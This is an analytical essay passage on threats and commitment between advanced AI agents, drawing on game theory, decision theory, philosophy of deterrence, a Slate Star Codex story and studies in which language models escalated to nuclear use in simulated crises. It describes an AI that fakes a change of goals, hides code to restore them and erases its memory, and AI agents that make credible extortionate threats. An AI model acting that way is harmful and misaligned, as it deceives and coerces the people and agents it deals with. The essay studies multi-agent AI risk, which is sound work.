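Some disasters are so bad for both sides that neither could believably threaten to cause them. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance," in which one side threatens a confrontation that might escalate to disaster because neither side fully controls it. Brinkmanship is the deliberate use of this risk to make the other side give way.

Suppose B has seized 20 but can still return it. A can start a confrontation that might end with A losing everything and filling B's region with things B hates. That disaster is worth 0 to A and −40 to B. A would not cause it deliberately, since it still has 50. It might, however, accept a confrontation with a 25% chance of disaster:

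- If A takes the risk and B then returns the 20, A's expected payoff is 0.75 × 70 = 52.5, compared with 50 for doing nothing.
- If B takes the risk and A then gives up, B's expected payoff is 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 40 = 27.5, compared with 30 for returning the 20 at once.

A would accept a risk of up to 28.6% to win, but B would accept at most 22.2%. If the confrontation carries a risk between these two figures, B can believe that A will start it, and B does better to give way.

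The result depends on who has more to lose. If the disaster left both sides with nothing, A would still accept a 28.6% risk of disaster, but B would accept up to 40%. B could outlast A because A is richer and so puts more at risk for the same 20.

Brinkmanship can also go further than either side would have accepted at the start. If each stage of a confrontation carries a 10% chance of disaster, each side will accept one more stage whenever it expects the other to give way afterwards, and the risk they have survived no longer affects that decision. Over five stages, the total chance of disaster is 41%.

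The risk must also be real. B may suspect that A is capable enough to stop the confrontation at any moment. A could leave the outcome to a random device, but then B would have to trust the device.

### What a superintelligence could do

In work done at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Leskelä classified the ways AI systems might make commitments to one another. These include automatic devices, reputation, and several methods that depend on inspecting minds or building new ones.

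| Mechanism | How it supports a commitment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Agents inspect each other's internal workings | Trained systems may be as opaque as brains |
| Arbitrator | A much more capable system, built jointly, checks each agent's intentions | It may cost more than the agreements are worth |
| Network of trust | Agents that already trust each other vouch for third parties | It depends on who happens to trust whom |
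| Automatic device | A simple mechanism responds without further decisions | It is rigid and can respond by mistake |
| Delegation | An agent with different incentives acts for its principal | The delegate may be as hard to read as the principal |
| Reputation | An agent that breaks its word loses future trust | It is weak when stakes rise or dealings end |

Leskelä compares commitment mechanisms by the range of commitments they allow, their dependence on particular AI designs, and the resources they require, and finds that all have potentially serious drawbacks. Many also need both sides to cooperate. A trading partner has reason to help verify a promise, but the target of a threat may refuse to look at the evidence. Leskelä therefore expects it to be easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion, except when a simple destructive device is enough to back the threat.

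Deterrence falls between the two. B has no reason to help A bind itself to retaliate. But if A is already bound, B would want to know, because breaching the bargain would leave B with nothing.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an advanced AI system might change what it values to make its threats and promises credible. Suppose A comes to value punishing a breach at 15. Retaliation would then be worth 55 to A, compared with 50 for doing nothing. The change is also worthwhile by A's old goals, because if B believes A has changed, B complies and A keeps 70.

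Miller and colleagues think an agent will usually change its goals in this way only if it expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. The last condition is hard to meet because A would do even better if B believed in the change without A having made it. A could also sincerely change its goals but hide a program that later restores the old ones, then erase its memory of having done so. B knows that A has a motive to do this, so it trusts the apparent change less.

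An agent's behaviour may reveal its goals, particularly to observers about as intelligent as the agent. Miller and colleagues add that an agent spread over light-years would have more trouble coordinating a deception. But ordinary behaviour reveals little about a desire for revenge that matters only after a breach. The new goal must also be to harm B only if B breaches the bargain, because B would have no reason to comply if the agent wanted to harm it anyway.

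The ability to change goals also makes reputation less useful. An agent that has broken a promise could modify itself to regain trust, so it loses less by breaking one, and others have less reason to rely on its record. An agent that could bind itself to honesty but chooses not to may also look dishonest, though no one would have suspected it if it had lacked the option.

*Building a bound successor.* A could keep its own goals and give its weapons to a successor that wants to retaliate. Leskelä cites a similar case from economics. A company's owners can deter new competitors by appointing a manager whose only responsibility is to keep the company in the market, because such a manager may resist a competitor even when that lowers profits. B would have to believe both that the successor wants to retaliate and that A cannot recall or replace it. If the successor is as complex as A, B may find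 its goals just as hard to determine as A's.

Leskelä suggests training a delegate for one bargaining situation and letting the other side observe the training. Such a delegate might be able to agree to terms, but enforcing them would probably require a more general agent, which would bring back the original problem.

*Acting through auditable subagents.* A might use one subagent to detect breaches and another to retaliate, and let B examine both. Small, specialised systems should be easier to understand than the whole of A. Leskelä doubts that the parts of an effective mind could be separate enough for this to work, because an agent might misuse modules that look trustworthy. For example, A could feed false data to a detector that works correctly. To be convinced, B would have to inspect the sensors, the weapons and A's means of overriding them, as well as the subagents' code.

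All these methods would also be useful for extortion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that giving AI agents the ability to commit is a natural way to make them trustworthy, but may also let them make credible threats and encourage brinkmanship. AI-controlled weapons could make coercion more frequent by backing up complicated demands. Some commitments may be credible only if humans cannot intervene, which would give people a reason to delegate more decisions to AI.

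*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also gives the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the hacker can commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. The hacker has already done the harm and needs a credible promise to undo it, which the victim would gladly help verify. Leskelä expects extortion to be harder to support than cooperation, but that difficulty offers little protection when an extortionist can act first and then sell the remedy.

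### Simulated nuclear crises between language models

Current AI systems offer some evidence of how threats between artificial agents might work. Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve games had explicit deadlines.

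On each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15% chance of escalating by accident. Only the side responsible knew that the escalation was unintended.

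Most threats failed. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions and 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats. Payne gives two figures for how often they de-escalated after actual nuclear use: 18%, and 4 cases out of 28, or 14%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. According to Payne, the few successes came when the threatener had already shown that it would follow through.

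Payne's other figures only weakly support this explanation. GPT-5.2 made 241 conditional threats and often failed to back them up. Claude made 34, and at the nuclear level it usually went further than it had announced. Yet opponents de-escalated at almost the same rate, 27% for GPT-5.2 and 29% for Claude. After nuclear use, they backed down in 2 of 7 cases for GPT-5.2 and 1 of 12 for Claude. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's attacks may have had more effect because its earlier restraint made them unexpected. With so few cases, the difference could also be due to chance.

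Reputation had a clearer effect on the models' written reasoning. Rival models wrote that GPT-5.2 threatened more than it carried out, and they discounted its threats. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without deadlines but won six of eight with deadlines. In two of the games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack. This fits Leskelä's point that conduct at low stakes is a poor guide to conduct at high stakes. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two.

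Payne also argues that high mutual credibility can speed up escalation, because the game Claude played against itself reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. But both sides were also highly credible when GPT-5.2 played itself, and that game lasted all 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. Each matchup was played only once, which is too little evidence to tell whether credibility speeds up escalation.

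The rules probably contributed to the failure of threats. Territory moved towards the side that took the more escalatory action, so backing down usually meant losing ground. The scenarios also warned players that weakness would have severe consequences, such as allies defecting. Threats against cities counted for less in the scoring until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so the game rewarded acting over threatening. The 25% rate does not show how much the threats achieved, because it does not account for how often opponents would have de-escalated without them.

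Nobody appears to have published a replication of the tournament. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a separate wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed nations with a border dispute. Payne cites two earlier studies that also found aggression. Rivera and colleagues (2024) observed escalation by several language models, and Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found models more aggressive than human experts in a simulated US–China crisis. These studies make it less likely that the aggression was peculiar to Payne's game, but they do not confirm the figures for deterrence.

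A simulation can show how particular models bluff, interpret threats and respond to deadlines under given rules, but it is much weaker evidence about how superintelligences pursuing their own goals would behave. The models lost nothing when their fictional countries did, and Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted in Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, suggests that models may not understand stakes as humans do. The players also had no way to bind themselves, so the tournament tested announcements, reputation and the risk of accidents, but not automatic retaliation, altered goals or bound successors.

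## Whether it is rational to retaliate once deterrence has failed

Backward reasoning implies that A would do nothing after a breach. A can avoid this by changing its situation, for instance with a deposit, a machine or a new goal. Some philosophers argue that A doesn't need to change its situation, because retaliating can be rational even when it leaves A worse off. Others think A can have good reason to adopt a policy of retaliation but no good reason to carry it out.

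Suppose A has 70 and would lose 30 of it if B attacked, then a further 20 if A retaliated. B can tell whether A intends to retaliate, so A can't deter B by bluffing.

| A's policy | Chance that B attacks | A's loss if B attacks | A's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retaliate | 0.5 | 30 | 15 |
| Always retaliate | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |

The policy of retaliation reduces A's expected loss by 5. That benefit would disappear if the chance of attack under the policy rose to 0.3, since A's expected loss would then be 0.3 × 50 = 15, the same as without the policy. But if B attacks anyway, A has already lost 30 and will lose 20 more by retaliating.

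### Kavka's paradox

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. Leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill millions of innocent people. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

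Kavka relied on the limited moral premise that when an enormous amount of harm and injustice is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. An intention usually matters only because it leads to an act. A deterrent intention also affects what someone else does, and if it succeeds, the threatened act never happens. Kavka thought these separate effects could justify the intention even though the act itself would be unjustified. He expected few real cases to meet all his conditions, because bluffing is usually a promising alternative.

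In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis (1984) separated this moral paradox from one about rationality, in which forming an intention serves an agent's ends but carrying it out would not. A faces the paradox about rationality, because it gains 5 by forming the intention but would lose 20 by acting on it. This paradox arises whatever A's goals are, even if no human would consider them good.

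Kavka also argued that a rational and morally good agent could not form the intention to retaliate, because it knows it would have conclusive reasons not to, and a rational agent's intentions follow its reasons. It might therefore be right for the agent to corrupt itself, for example through a re-education programme that left it willing to retaliate. Kavka compared this to handing the weapons to a vengeful person or an automatic machine, except that the agent hands them to its own future self. By the same argument, an agent that already wanted revenge might do wrong by reforming.

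A could do something similar by changing its goals, as Miller and colleagues suggested. With these numbers, it would have to value punishing an attack at more than 20.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) shows that the same difficulty arises without threats. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money will be in your account the next morning. You are then free to change your mind about drinking the toxin.

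You would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or have lost the chance to get it, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this now, so you expect not to drink. Planning to change your mind after midnight does not help, because you would not then intend to drink. The contract also forbids hiring a hypnotist or arranging a penalty for not drinking.

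Kavka's explanation is that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than commands one can give oneself. A reason to have an intention is not a reason to carry it out. He compared intentions to beliefs, which a person cannot adopt just because they would be useful.

If Kavka is right, A can't intend to retaliate merely because the intention would save it 5. But the billionaire's contract rules out tricks, and deterrence doesn't, because B cares whether A will retaliate, not whether A's disposition counts as a rational intention. An agent that can rewrite itself could install the disposition directly. The remaining questions would be what it loses by doing so and how it can prove the change to B. The puzzle is harder for an agent that wants to be believed without changing itself.

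### Gauthier's argument for retaliating

In 1984 the philosopher David Gauthier argued that A could remain as it is, because retaliating would be rational after all. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, sets out this theory and Gauthier's later revision of it. Applied to A, the argument has five steps:

1. Rational deliberation should serve an agent's aim, which is for things to go as well as possible by its own standards.
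2. Adopting an intention can serve that aim by changing what others do, even if carrying it out would not.
3. The intention to retaliate lowers A's expected loss from 15 to 10, and no cheaper method is available. It is therefore rational for A to adopt it.
4. If it was rational to adopt an intention, it is rational to carry it out, unless the circumstances differ from those the agent foresaw or its original reasoning was mistaken.
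5. A foresaw a 0.2 chance of attack and still thinks it reasoned correctly. When B attacks, it is therefore rational for A to retaliate.

The fourth step is the disputed one. Gauthier defended it by arguing that a rational agent can intend only what it expects to be rational. If retaliating were irrational, A could not adopt the policy and would expect to lose 15 instead of 10. He thought an account of rationality was defective if it made its followers do worse by their own standards. Dworkin (1985) took a similar view in *Nuclear Intentions*, holding that someone who makes a legitimate threat needs no separate justification for carrying it out.

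MacIntosh finds it odd that an agent's values could justify an act that directly frustrates them. In his version of the case, the nation hates harm of every kind, so retaliating after an attack produces the outcome it most wants to avoid.

He also raises what he calls the reversion problem. Before B decides, A does best to be disposed to retaliate, but once B has acted on what it saw of A's disposition, A does better with a different one. If rationality means having the disposition that best serves one's aim, A seems to have reason to drop the retaliatory disposition just when it would have to act on it.

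### Lewis and Parfit

Lewis accepted that A should form the intention to retaliate but denied that A should carry it out. Gauthier had said that nobody could consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it required. Lewis replied that forming the intention and retaliating later are different acts, so it can be right to form the intention and wrong to retaliate, even though the intention may cause the retaliation.

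Lewis also considered an objection to his own view. To implant an intention, an agent must implant something that will motivate it, presumably a desire. Once A wants to retaliate, retaliating gets it what it wants, so retaliation would seem rational after all. Lewis answered that this is rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire doesn't fit with the rest of what the agent wants. MacIntosh argues instead that when forming such an intention would advance an agent's aim, the agent should first revise the aim so that carrying out the intention advances it too.

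If A adds a desire for revenge but keeps its other goals, those goals still give it a reason to look for a way around that desire after an attack. If A instead revises its aim completely, it has no such reason, but it has given up part of what it was trying to protect.

Lewis did not think real nuclear deterrence was paradoxical. A commander whose country had just suffered a large attack would not know how much of the country remained or which enemy weapons had not been fired. A counterattack might be useless, but it might also disarm the enemy or stop the war. Lewis thought the threat of a counterattack with one of these aims was frightening enough to deter, so nobody needed to intend useless revenge.

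The same could be true of A. Suppose B would otherwise take the 40 that A has left. Retaliating would use up 20 of that, but if it had a 50% chance of stopping B, A would keep 10 on average instead of nothing, and so would have an ordinary reason to retaliate. But Lewis's argument depends on the commander not knowing what a counterattack would achieve. A superintelligence might know much more about this, and so might know that a counterattack would achieve nothing.

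Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), agreed with Lewis that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. He imagined two people alone on an island who are transparent, meaning each can see what the other is disposed to do. One makes himself a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, and forces the other to work for him by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. The other can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in, because the bomber can see this and has nothing to gain from threatening him.

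The bomber had good reason to become someone who fulfils threats, and the other person had good reason to become someone who ignores them. If the bomber still makes the threat by mistake, both will die. Gauthier's fourth step implies that both the refusal and the explosion would be rational, because each follows from a disposition that was rational to acquire. Parfit thought that knowingly bringing about such a disaster would be irrational, even though acquiring the disposition had been rational.

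### Gauthier's change of mind

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew his defence of threats but kept his defence of promises, which he called assurances. In his example, two farmers need help with their harvests, and one farmer's crops ripen first. His neighbour will help him only if she expects his help in return. He is a poor liar, and he will gain nothing by returning the favour because he is about to retire to Florida. Gauthier argued that he should help her anyway, because making and keeping the promise leaves him better off than making no promise.

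Gauthier's new test is that an agent should carry out a commitment if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made one. He would therefore drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day of illness are better than neither. A failed threat does not pass this test, because retaliating leaves A with 20. Without the policy, A would have had 40 if B had attacked anyway, or 55 on average. Since A knows in advance that it would have no good reason to retaliate, it cannot sincerely threaten to.

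When its threat fails, A also learns that the policy has made things worse. A thought the policy was the best option when it adopted it, and given what it knew then, it was right. A farmer whose neighbour has helped him learns nothing like this, because his promise has done exactly what he hoped.

The test also excludes some useful promises. Gauthier gives an example in which exchanging help is worth 8 to the farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while going without help is worth 5. The promise is worth 6.4 on average, so the farmer should want to make it. But his neighbour will help only if the promise is unconditional, and if the farmer is unlucky, keeping it will leave him worse off than if he had never made it.

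Gauthier's solution was to judge whole policies instead of single commitments. Suppose A faces ten rivals like B. If it never retaliates, it expects five attacks and a total loss of 150. If it always retaliates, it loses 50 in each attack, for a total of 100 after two attacks and 150 after three. Retaliating against the first attacker then passes the test, because A is still better off than if it had never had the policy.

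Gauthier made an exception for what he called apocalyptic threats, which would bring disaster on the agent that carried them out. Suppose that A would lose 200 by retaliating, but that its threat reduced each rival's chance of attacking to 0.01. A's expected loss would be only 23. But if a single rival attacked and A retaliated, A would lose 230, which is more than the 150 it expected to lose without any policy. A would then have no good reason to retaliate, so it could not sincerely make the threat.

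Gauthier admitted that his view leaves some rational agents unable to make a threat that would save them. It is also of little help to two superintelligences that face each other only once, because A would have no earlier successes to offset what it would lose by retaliating.

### Choosing acts or choosing policies

Decision theorists disagree about a similar question. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, given everything it knows. Once B has attacked, A can't change that, so it should not retaliate, because it keeps 40 if it holds back and only 20 if it retaliates. Before an attack, the same theory implies that A should bind itself to retaliate if it can, because this would make B less likely to attack. A should be willing to give up as much as 5 for a device that forces it to retaliate. Without such a device, A can deter B only if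 B wrongly expects it to retaliate.

Parfit's hitchhiker is a standard case against this approach. A man is stranded in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to town if he will pay her $100 when they arrive. He has no money with him, and she is very good at telling whether people mean what they say. Once he is in town, paying gains him nothing, so an agent that follows causal decision theory would not pay. The driver foresees this and leaves him to die.

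Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory both imply that he should pay. An updateless agent follows the complete policy that would have been best before it learned which situation it was in. An agent using functional decision theory treats its choice as the output of a procedure. The same output appears wherever someone runs or accurately models that procedure, including in the driver's prediction. If the procedure returns "don't pay", she will have predicted that and driven away.

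Under both theories, A should choose from the table of policies. A policy of retaliating has an expected loss of 10, compared with 15 for not retaliating, so A should retaliate even after an attack has happened. On this view, A needs no binding device or change of goals.

The hitchhiker case only partly supports this conclusion. The hitchhiker pays after his policy has saved his life, so Gauthier's later test also requires him to pay. A, however, would retaliate only after its policy had failed. Someone could therefore agree that the hitchhiker should pay and still think that A should not retaliate.

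Counterfactual mugging is a closer comparison. In the version Scott Alexander gives in the Slate Star Codex post *The Hour I First Believed*, God tells you that he has flipped a coin. If it had come up tails, he would have given you $1,000,000, but only if he predicted that you would pay him $5 on heads. It came up heads, and he asks for the $5. A policy of paying was worth $499,997.50 on average before the flip, but paying now gains you nothing. Alexander says most people don't want to pay, but anyone designing an AI would probably want it to pay.

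A is in the same position after an attack. Retaliating would mean giving up 20 because of what would have happened in the cases where its policy worked. Someone who refuses to pay God the $5 has the same reason to refuse to retaliate. Those who would pay think an agent should be judged by how its policy does across all the cases it might have faced, including those it now knows did not happen.

The argument for retaliating also depends on how well B can read A. Suppose B correctly identifies A's policy with probability a, and otherwise mistakes it for the opposite policy. A's expected loss is then

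- if it always retaliates: 50 × (0.5 − 0.3a) = 25 − 15a
- if it never retaliates: 30 × (0.2 + 0.3a) = 6 + 9a

Retaliating is the better policy only if a is above about 0.79. At a = 0.9, A expects to lose 11.5 if its policy is to retaliate and 14.1 if it is not. At a = 0.75, A expects to lose 13.75 with that policy and 12.75 without it, so even an updateless agent would not retaliate. If B never looks at A and relies on a general guess about superintelligences, A's real policy doesn't affect B's decision, and retaliating only adds to A's losses.

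### "The Demiurge's Older Brother"

Alexander's short story *The Demiurge’s Older Brother*, published on Slate Star Codex, takes this reasoning much further. It begins more than two billion years ago, when a dying civilisation has built a superintelligence called 9-tsiak to maximise a precisely defined quantity. Within milliseconds of waking, 9-tsiak starts looking for threats. The universe is already 12.8 billion years old, so other superintelligences have almost certainly come first. Even one only a few days older would have an overwhelming advantage and would probably destroy it.

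9-tsiak cannot win a war against such a rival, but it could spend thousands of years building weapons that would inflict heavy losses on the winner. It considers weapons that leave whole regions of space useless, undetectable plagues that minimise whatever a rival values, and artillery that hastens the end of the universe. It decides to negotiate its surrender in advance. In a sealed-off part of its mind, it simulates the oldest superintelligence in the universe and threatens to minimise that rival's values across a parsec of space unless they agree on fair terms.

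The simulated rival, Older Brother, replies that it is frightened. It is the oldest by definition but does not know that, and when it woke it made the same calculation as 9-tsiak. It describes two civilisations a thousand light years apart, each of which might already have produced a superintelligence that the other cannot yet see. Whichever wakes next does not know whether it is first or doomed. Both superintelligences would gain by agreeing that the stronger will protect the weaker's values. They could do this through a values handshake, in which both adopt a mixture of their values, or the stronger could leave the weaker its own star system.

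9-tsiak accepts. Older Brother cannot pursue its values if nobody ever builds it, so it also asks 9-tsiak to spare the civilisation that would have built it. 9-tsiak refuses, because beings that do not exist have no leverage. Older Brother then makes a second threat. If it does exist, it will destroy any superintelligence that has not committed to sparing Older Brother's makers in the case where Older Brother does not exist.

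9-tsiak objects that if Older Brother exists, its makers have already survived long enough to build it, so it will have no reason to carry out the threat. Older Brother replies by citing Parfit's hitchhiker. It says it is an algorithm whose behavior may determine whether anyone ever runs it, so it will act as though its choices could affect whether it comes to exist. It concedes that this may be crazy, but says 9-tsiak would still face the consequences.

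9-tsiak gives in and promises to compromise with every existing superintelligence and to spare the makers of every possible one. Older Brother insists that the promise includes sending no signals or probes to young civilisations and hiding any large construction work from them. The simulation then shuts itself down.

The story moves to Earth in 2114, where a man named Alban visits the Demiurge, a superintelligence that humans built sixty years earlier. He asks it about the Fermi paradox: if the universe has so many stars, what happened to all the aliens? "I DID," the Demiurge answers. It had protected humanity for billions of years before it existed, because older superintelligences spared any species that might build a successor capable of punishing them.

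### Whether the second threat should work

9-tsiak's first threat is an ordinary one apart from the simulation. It threatens harm to a rival that could exist now, in return for better terms. Older Brother's threat needs stronger assumptions:

- it will be strong enough to destroy 9-tsiak if they meet;
- it will be able to tell what 9-tsiak would have done if it had not existed;
- it will carry out the threat even though its own makers are safe;
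- 9-tsiak can predict all this without having met it;
- no equally likely agent will punish 9-tsiak for doing the opposite.

*The Demiurge's Older Brother* supports the assumption about strength by treating age as decisive. A reader commenting on the story doubted this because, after a short burst of self-improvement, a superintelligence could grow only as fast as it could reach new resources, so its location might matter more than its age. The assumption about knowledge is also demanding, because Older Brother would be punishing 9-tsiak for a policy, possibly one that 9-tsiak had never had occasion to follow.

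Under causal decision theory, Older Brother would not spend resources on punishing 9-tsiak, because it already exists and destroying 9-tsiak cannot make its own past any safer. Under Gauthier's later test, punishing would be rational if the policy really did save Older Brother's makers, because Older Brother would then be better off using resources to punish than never having existed. But it would need some reason to believe that the policy had saved them.

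For an updateless agent, whether retaliation is rational depends on how much a policy of retaliating raises its chance of existing. Suppose it values existing at 100, and its makers would survive to build it with probability 0.5 without the policy and 0.6 with it. The policy is then worthwhile if the expected loss from retaliating, given that the agent exists, is below about 16.7. If the policy raises the probability only to 0.51, the limit is just under 2.

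Punishing could leave an agent far worse off than that. Another reader pointed out that a superintelligence that had been conquering young civilisations might have more resources than its punisher and could win a war between them. The punisher's makers might also try to shut it down before it started one. A third reader thought that other superintelligences would not let an agent grow if they knew it had committed to destroying anyone who had not made the right promises. The policy could therefore make an agent less safe once it existed.

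No signal passes between 9-tsiak and Older Brother. *The Hour I First Believed* explains how two such agents could still make a deal, which Alexander calls acausal trade. In his example, two people in separate rooms play a game in which each does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Each has a perfect simulation of the other's brain, so each can work out what the other would agree to and check that the other will keep to it.

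9-tsiak has no such simulation. It invents Older Brother from general assumptions about what the oldest superintelligence would be like, so the threat comes from its own reasoning. That reasoning is evidence about real superintelligences only to the extent that they reason the same way. Agents that wake in the same position and face the same uncertainty might do so, which is the best argument for the story's conclusion. But different civilisations would build superintelligences for different purposes, and some might use causal decision theory and never make the threat. To base its policy on theirs, 9-tsiak must be able to predict which kinds are common, and the story doesn't show how it could.

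**Why 9-tsiak would model this threat and not the opposite one.** A reader suggested that a superintelligence should instead commit to killing every younger rival and every civilisation that might build one. It could also threaten anyone who spared young civilisations, since they would be helping to create competitors.

Under Myerson's rule, the choice depends on how much more likely an agent is to be punished for destroying young civilisations than for sparing them. Suppose 9-tsiak would lose 100 if another agent destroyed it as punishment for either choice, and would lose 2 in unused resources and hidden engineering by sparing young civilisations. It should spare them only if the probability of meeting an agent that punishes destruction is more than 0.02 higher than the probability of meeting one that punishes mercy. For example, it should spare them if it estimates these probabilities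 at 0.05 and 0.01, but not at 0.05 and 0.04.

There is some reason to expect the difference to favour mercy. Every superintelligence had makers that someone could have destroyed, so an agent that did not yet know whether it would exist would want others to spare its makers. An agent that already exists has the opposite interest, because young civilisations can only produce rivals for it. One reader compared an agreement among existing superintelligences to conquer such civilisations to companies colluding to keep new competitors out of a market. Only agents that exist can punish anyone, so Older Brother's threat is more likely only if enough of them still follow the policy they would have wanted before they knew they would exist.

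## Threats between agents that can read each other's decision procedures

9-tsiak had to guess how Older Brother would decide. If A and B could read each other's decision procedures, each would know how the other would respond to a breach, and each could bind itself by choosing the right procedure.

### Fixing the penalty together with the agreement

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program to act on its behalf. Each program can read the text of the others before it chooses an action, and all the actions take effect at the same time. These games are now called program games. Tennenholtz calls a Nash equilibrium between the programs a program equilibrium.

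Tennenholtz's main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other player's program has identical text and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate. If one player submits a different program instead, the other's program defects, so the player who switched gets no more than it would from mutual defection.

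A and B could use the same idea. Suppose that each can destroy everything on both sides, and that each submits this program:

1. Compare the other program's text with this one.
2. If they are the same, take 50 and leave the other side 50.
3. If they differ, use the weapons.

If A submits this program, B's choice has the following results.

| B's program | What A's program does | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
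| The same text | Takes 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Tries to take 70 | Uses the weapons | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the weapons at once | Uses the weapons | 0 | 0 |
| Takes 50, but in different words | Uses the weapons | 0 | 0 |

B gets 50 if it submits the same program as A and nothing if it submits any other. The same is true for A, so neither gains by changing programs. The penalty has to be severe enough, because if the programs could only start an ordinary war, A would submit a different one and get 60 instead of 50.

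In the earlier example, B seized 20 and A then had to decide whether to retaliate at a loss. Here A has no such decision to make, because it sets both B's share and the penalty in the program it submits. A's program also doesn't have to wait for B to act. If B's program would keep the agreement for a century and then seize 20, A's program can read that plan and respond at the start. Even a breach that would disarm A gives B no head start, because both programs act at once.

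This result depends on strong assumptions. Neither agent can replace or override its program after the other has read it. In Tennenholtz's model a shared computer runs the programs, though he notes that the computer doesn't need authority to carry out the actions they select. A and B have no such computer. Each program would need real control over its owner's weapons, and the other side would have to verify this, so A and B would still need something like the automatic devices or bound successors described earlier. Each must also read the other's real program, since a false or incomplete copy would defeat the arrangement.

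The programs also have to finish running. Tennenholtz ensures this by using a language without loops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) instead allows a default outcome, such as treating a program that never finishes as if it had defected. It also points out that a program doesn't need to receive its own text for comparison, because it can be written to reproduce that text.

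Finally, both sides know all the payoffs. Fearon counted private information among the causes of war, and *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* notes that earlier work on program games neglected it. The paper adds devices that reveal private information only under certain conditions, and gives sufficient conditions for agents with them to reach efficient outcomes.

### The commitment folk theorem

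Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two retailers each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) avoids this problem by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment, not on the resulting action. Each advertisement must then specify a price for each advertisement the competitor might publish.

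Their theorem applies to any game in which two players each have a finite number of actions. It concerns pairs of payoffs that meet two conditions:

- *Feasible:* some combination of actions, or a lottery over several combinations, gives the players those payoffs.
- *Individually rational:* each player gets at least the lowest payoff that the other can hold it to.

For A, this lowest payoff is

v<sub>A</sub> = min<sub>b</sub> max<sub>a</sub> u<sub>A</sub>(a, b)

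where a and b are the strategies of A and B, which may be random, and u<sub>A</sub> is A's payoff. In words, B chooses the strategy that does A the most harm, given that A will respond as well as it can.

Kalai and colleagues prove that one set of commitment devices can make every such pair of payoffs the result of some Nash equilibrium. The devices are voluntary, so either player can decline to commit and play the original game.

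In the proof, each player submits a contract, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both name the same contract, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to draw an outcome from the contract's lottery. Neither player can rig the draw, because the result is uniformly random as long as one of the numbers is. If the contracts differ, each player takes its fallback action, which it chose to hold the other to the lowest payoff, so neither can gain by naming a different contract.

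Tennenholtz had already proved a more limited version, without shared lotteries. Shared lotteries help when the players can't divide what they want. In one example from Kalai and colleagues, a player gets 10 by fighting if the other gives way, and each gets 2 on average if both fight. If they randomise independently, the best equal result is an average of 3.125 each. A shared lottery over who gives way gives each player 5 on average. A and B can already divide their resources as finely as they like, so Tennenholtz's version covers most of what they need.

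The range of possible agreements depends on the worst that each can do to the other.

| Worst available penalty | Least B can hold A to | Least A can hold B to | A's share in a stable division of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary war | 60 | 20 | 60 to 80 |
| Destruction of everything | 0 | 0 | 0 to 100 |
| Creating things the other hates | −40 | −40 | 0 to 100 |

When A and B can each destroy everything, a division of 90 to 10 is as much an equilibrium as 50 to 50. The program only needs to be changed so that it takes 90 when acting for A and 10 when acting for B. It still uses the weapons if the texts differ. B gets 10 by submitting this program and nothing by submitting another, so it does not gain by switching. Wasteful agreements can also be stable, such as one in which A and B burn 20 and keep 40 each. With the penalties in the last row, B could even be bound to terms worse for it than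 getting nothing, provided they were better than −40.

Mutual destruction is also an equilibrium. If both programs use the weapons regardless of the other's text, neither side can save anything by changing its own program.

Nash's model of variable threats gave A and B 50 each in this situation only because it included a rule for the final division, which the folk theorem lacks. A readable threat of retaliation can therefore keep an agreement in place without making it fair, and a program can enforce an extortionate demand just as well as it can deter a breach.

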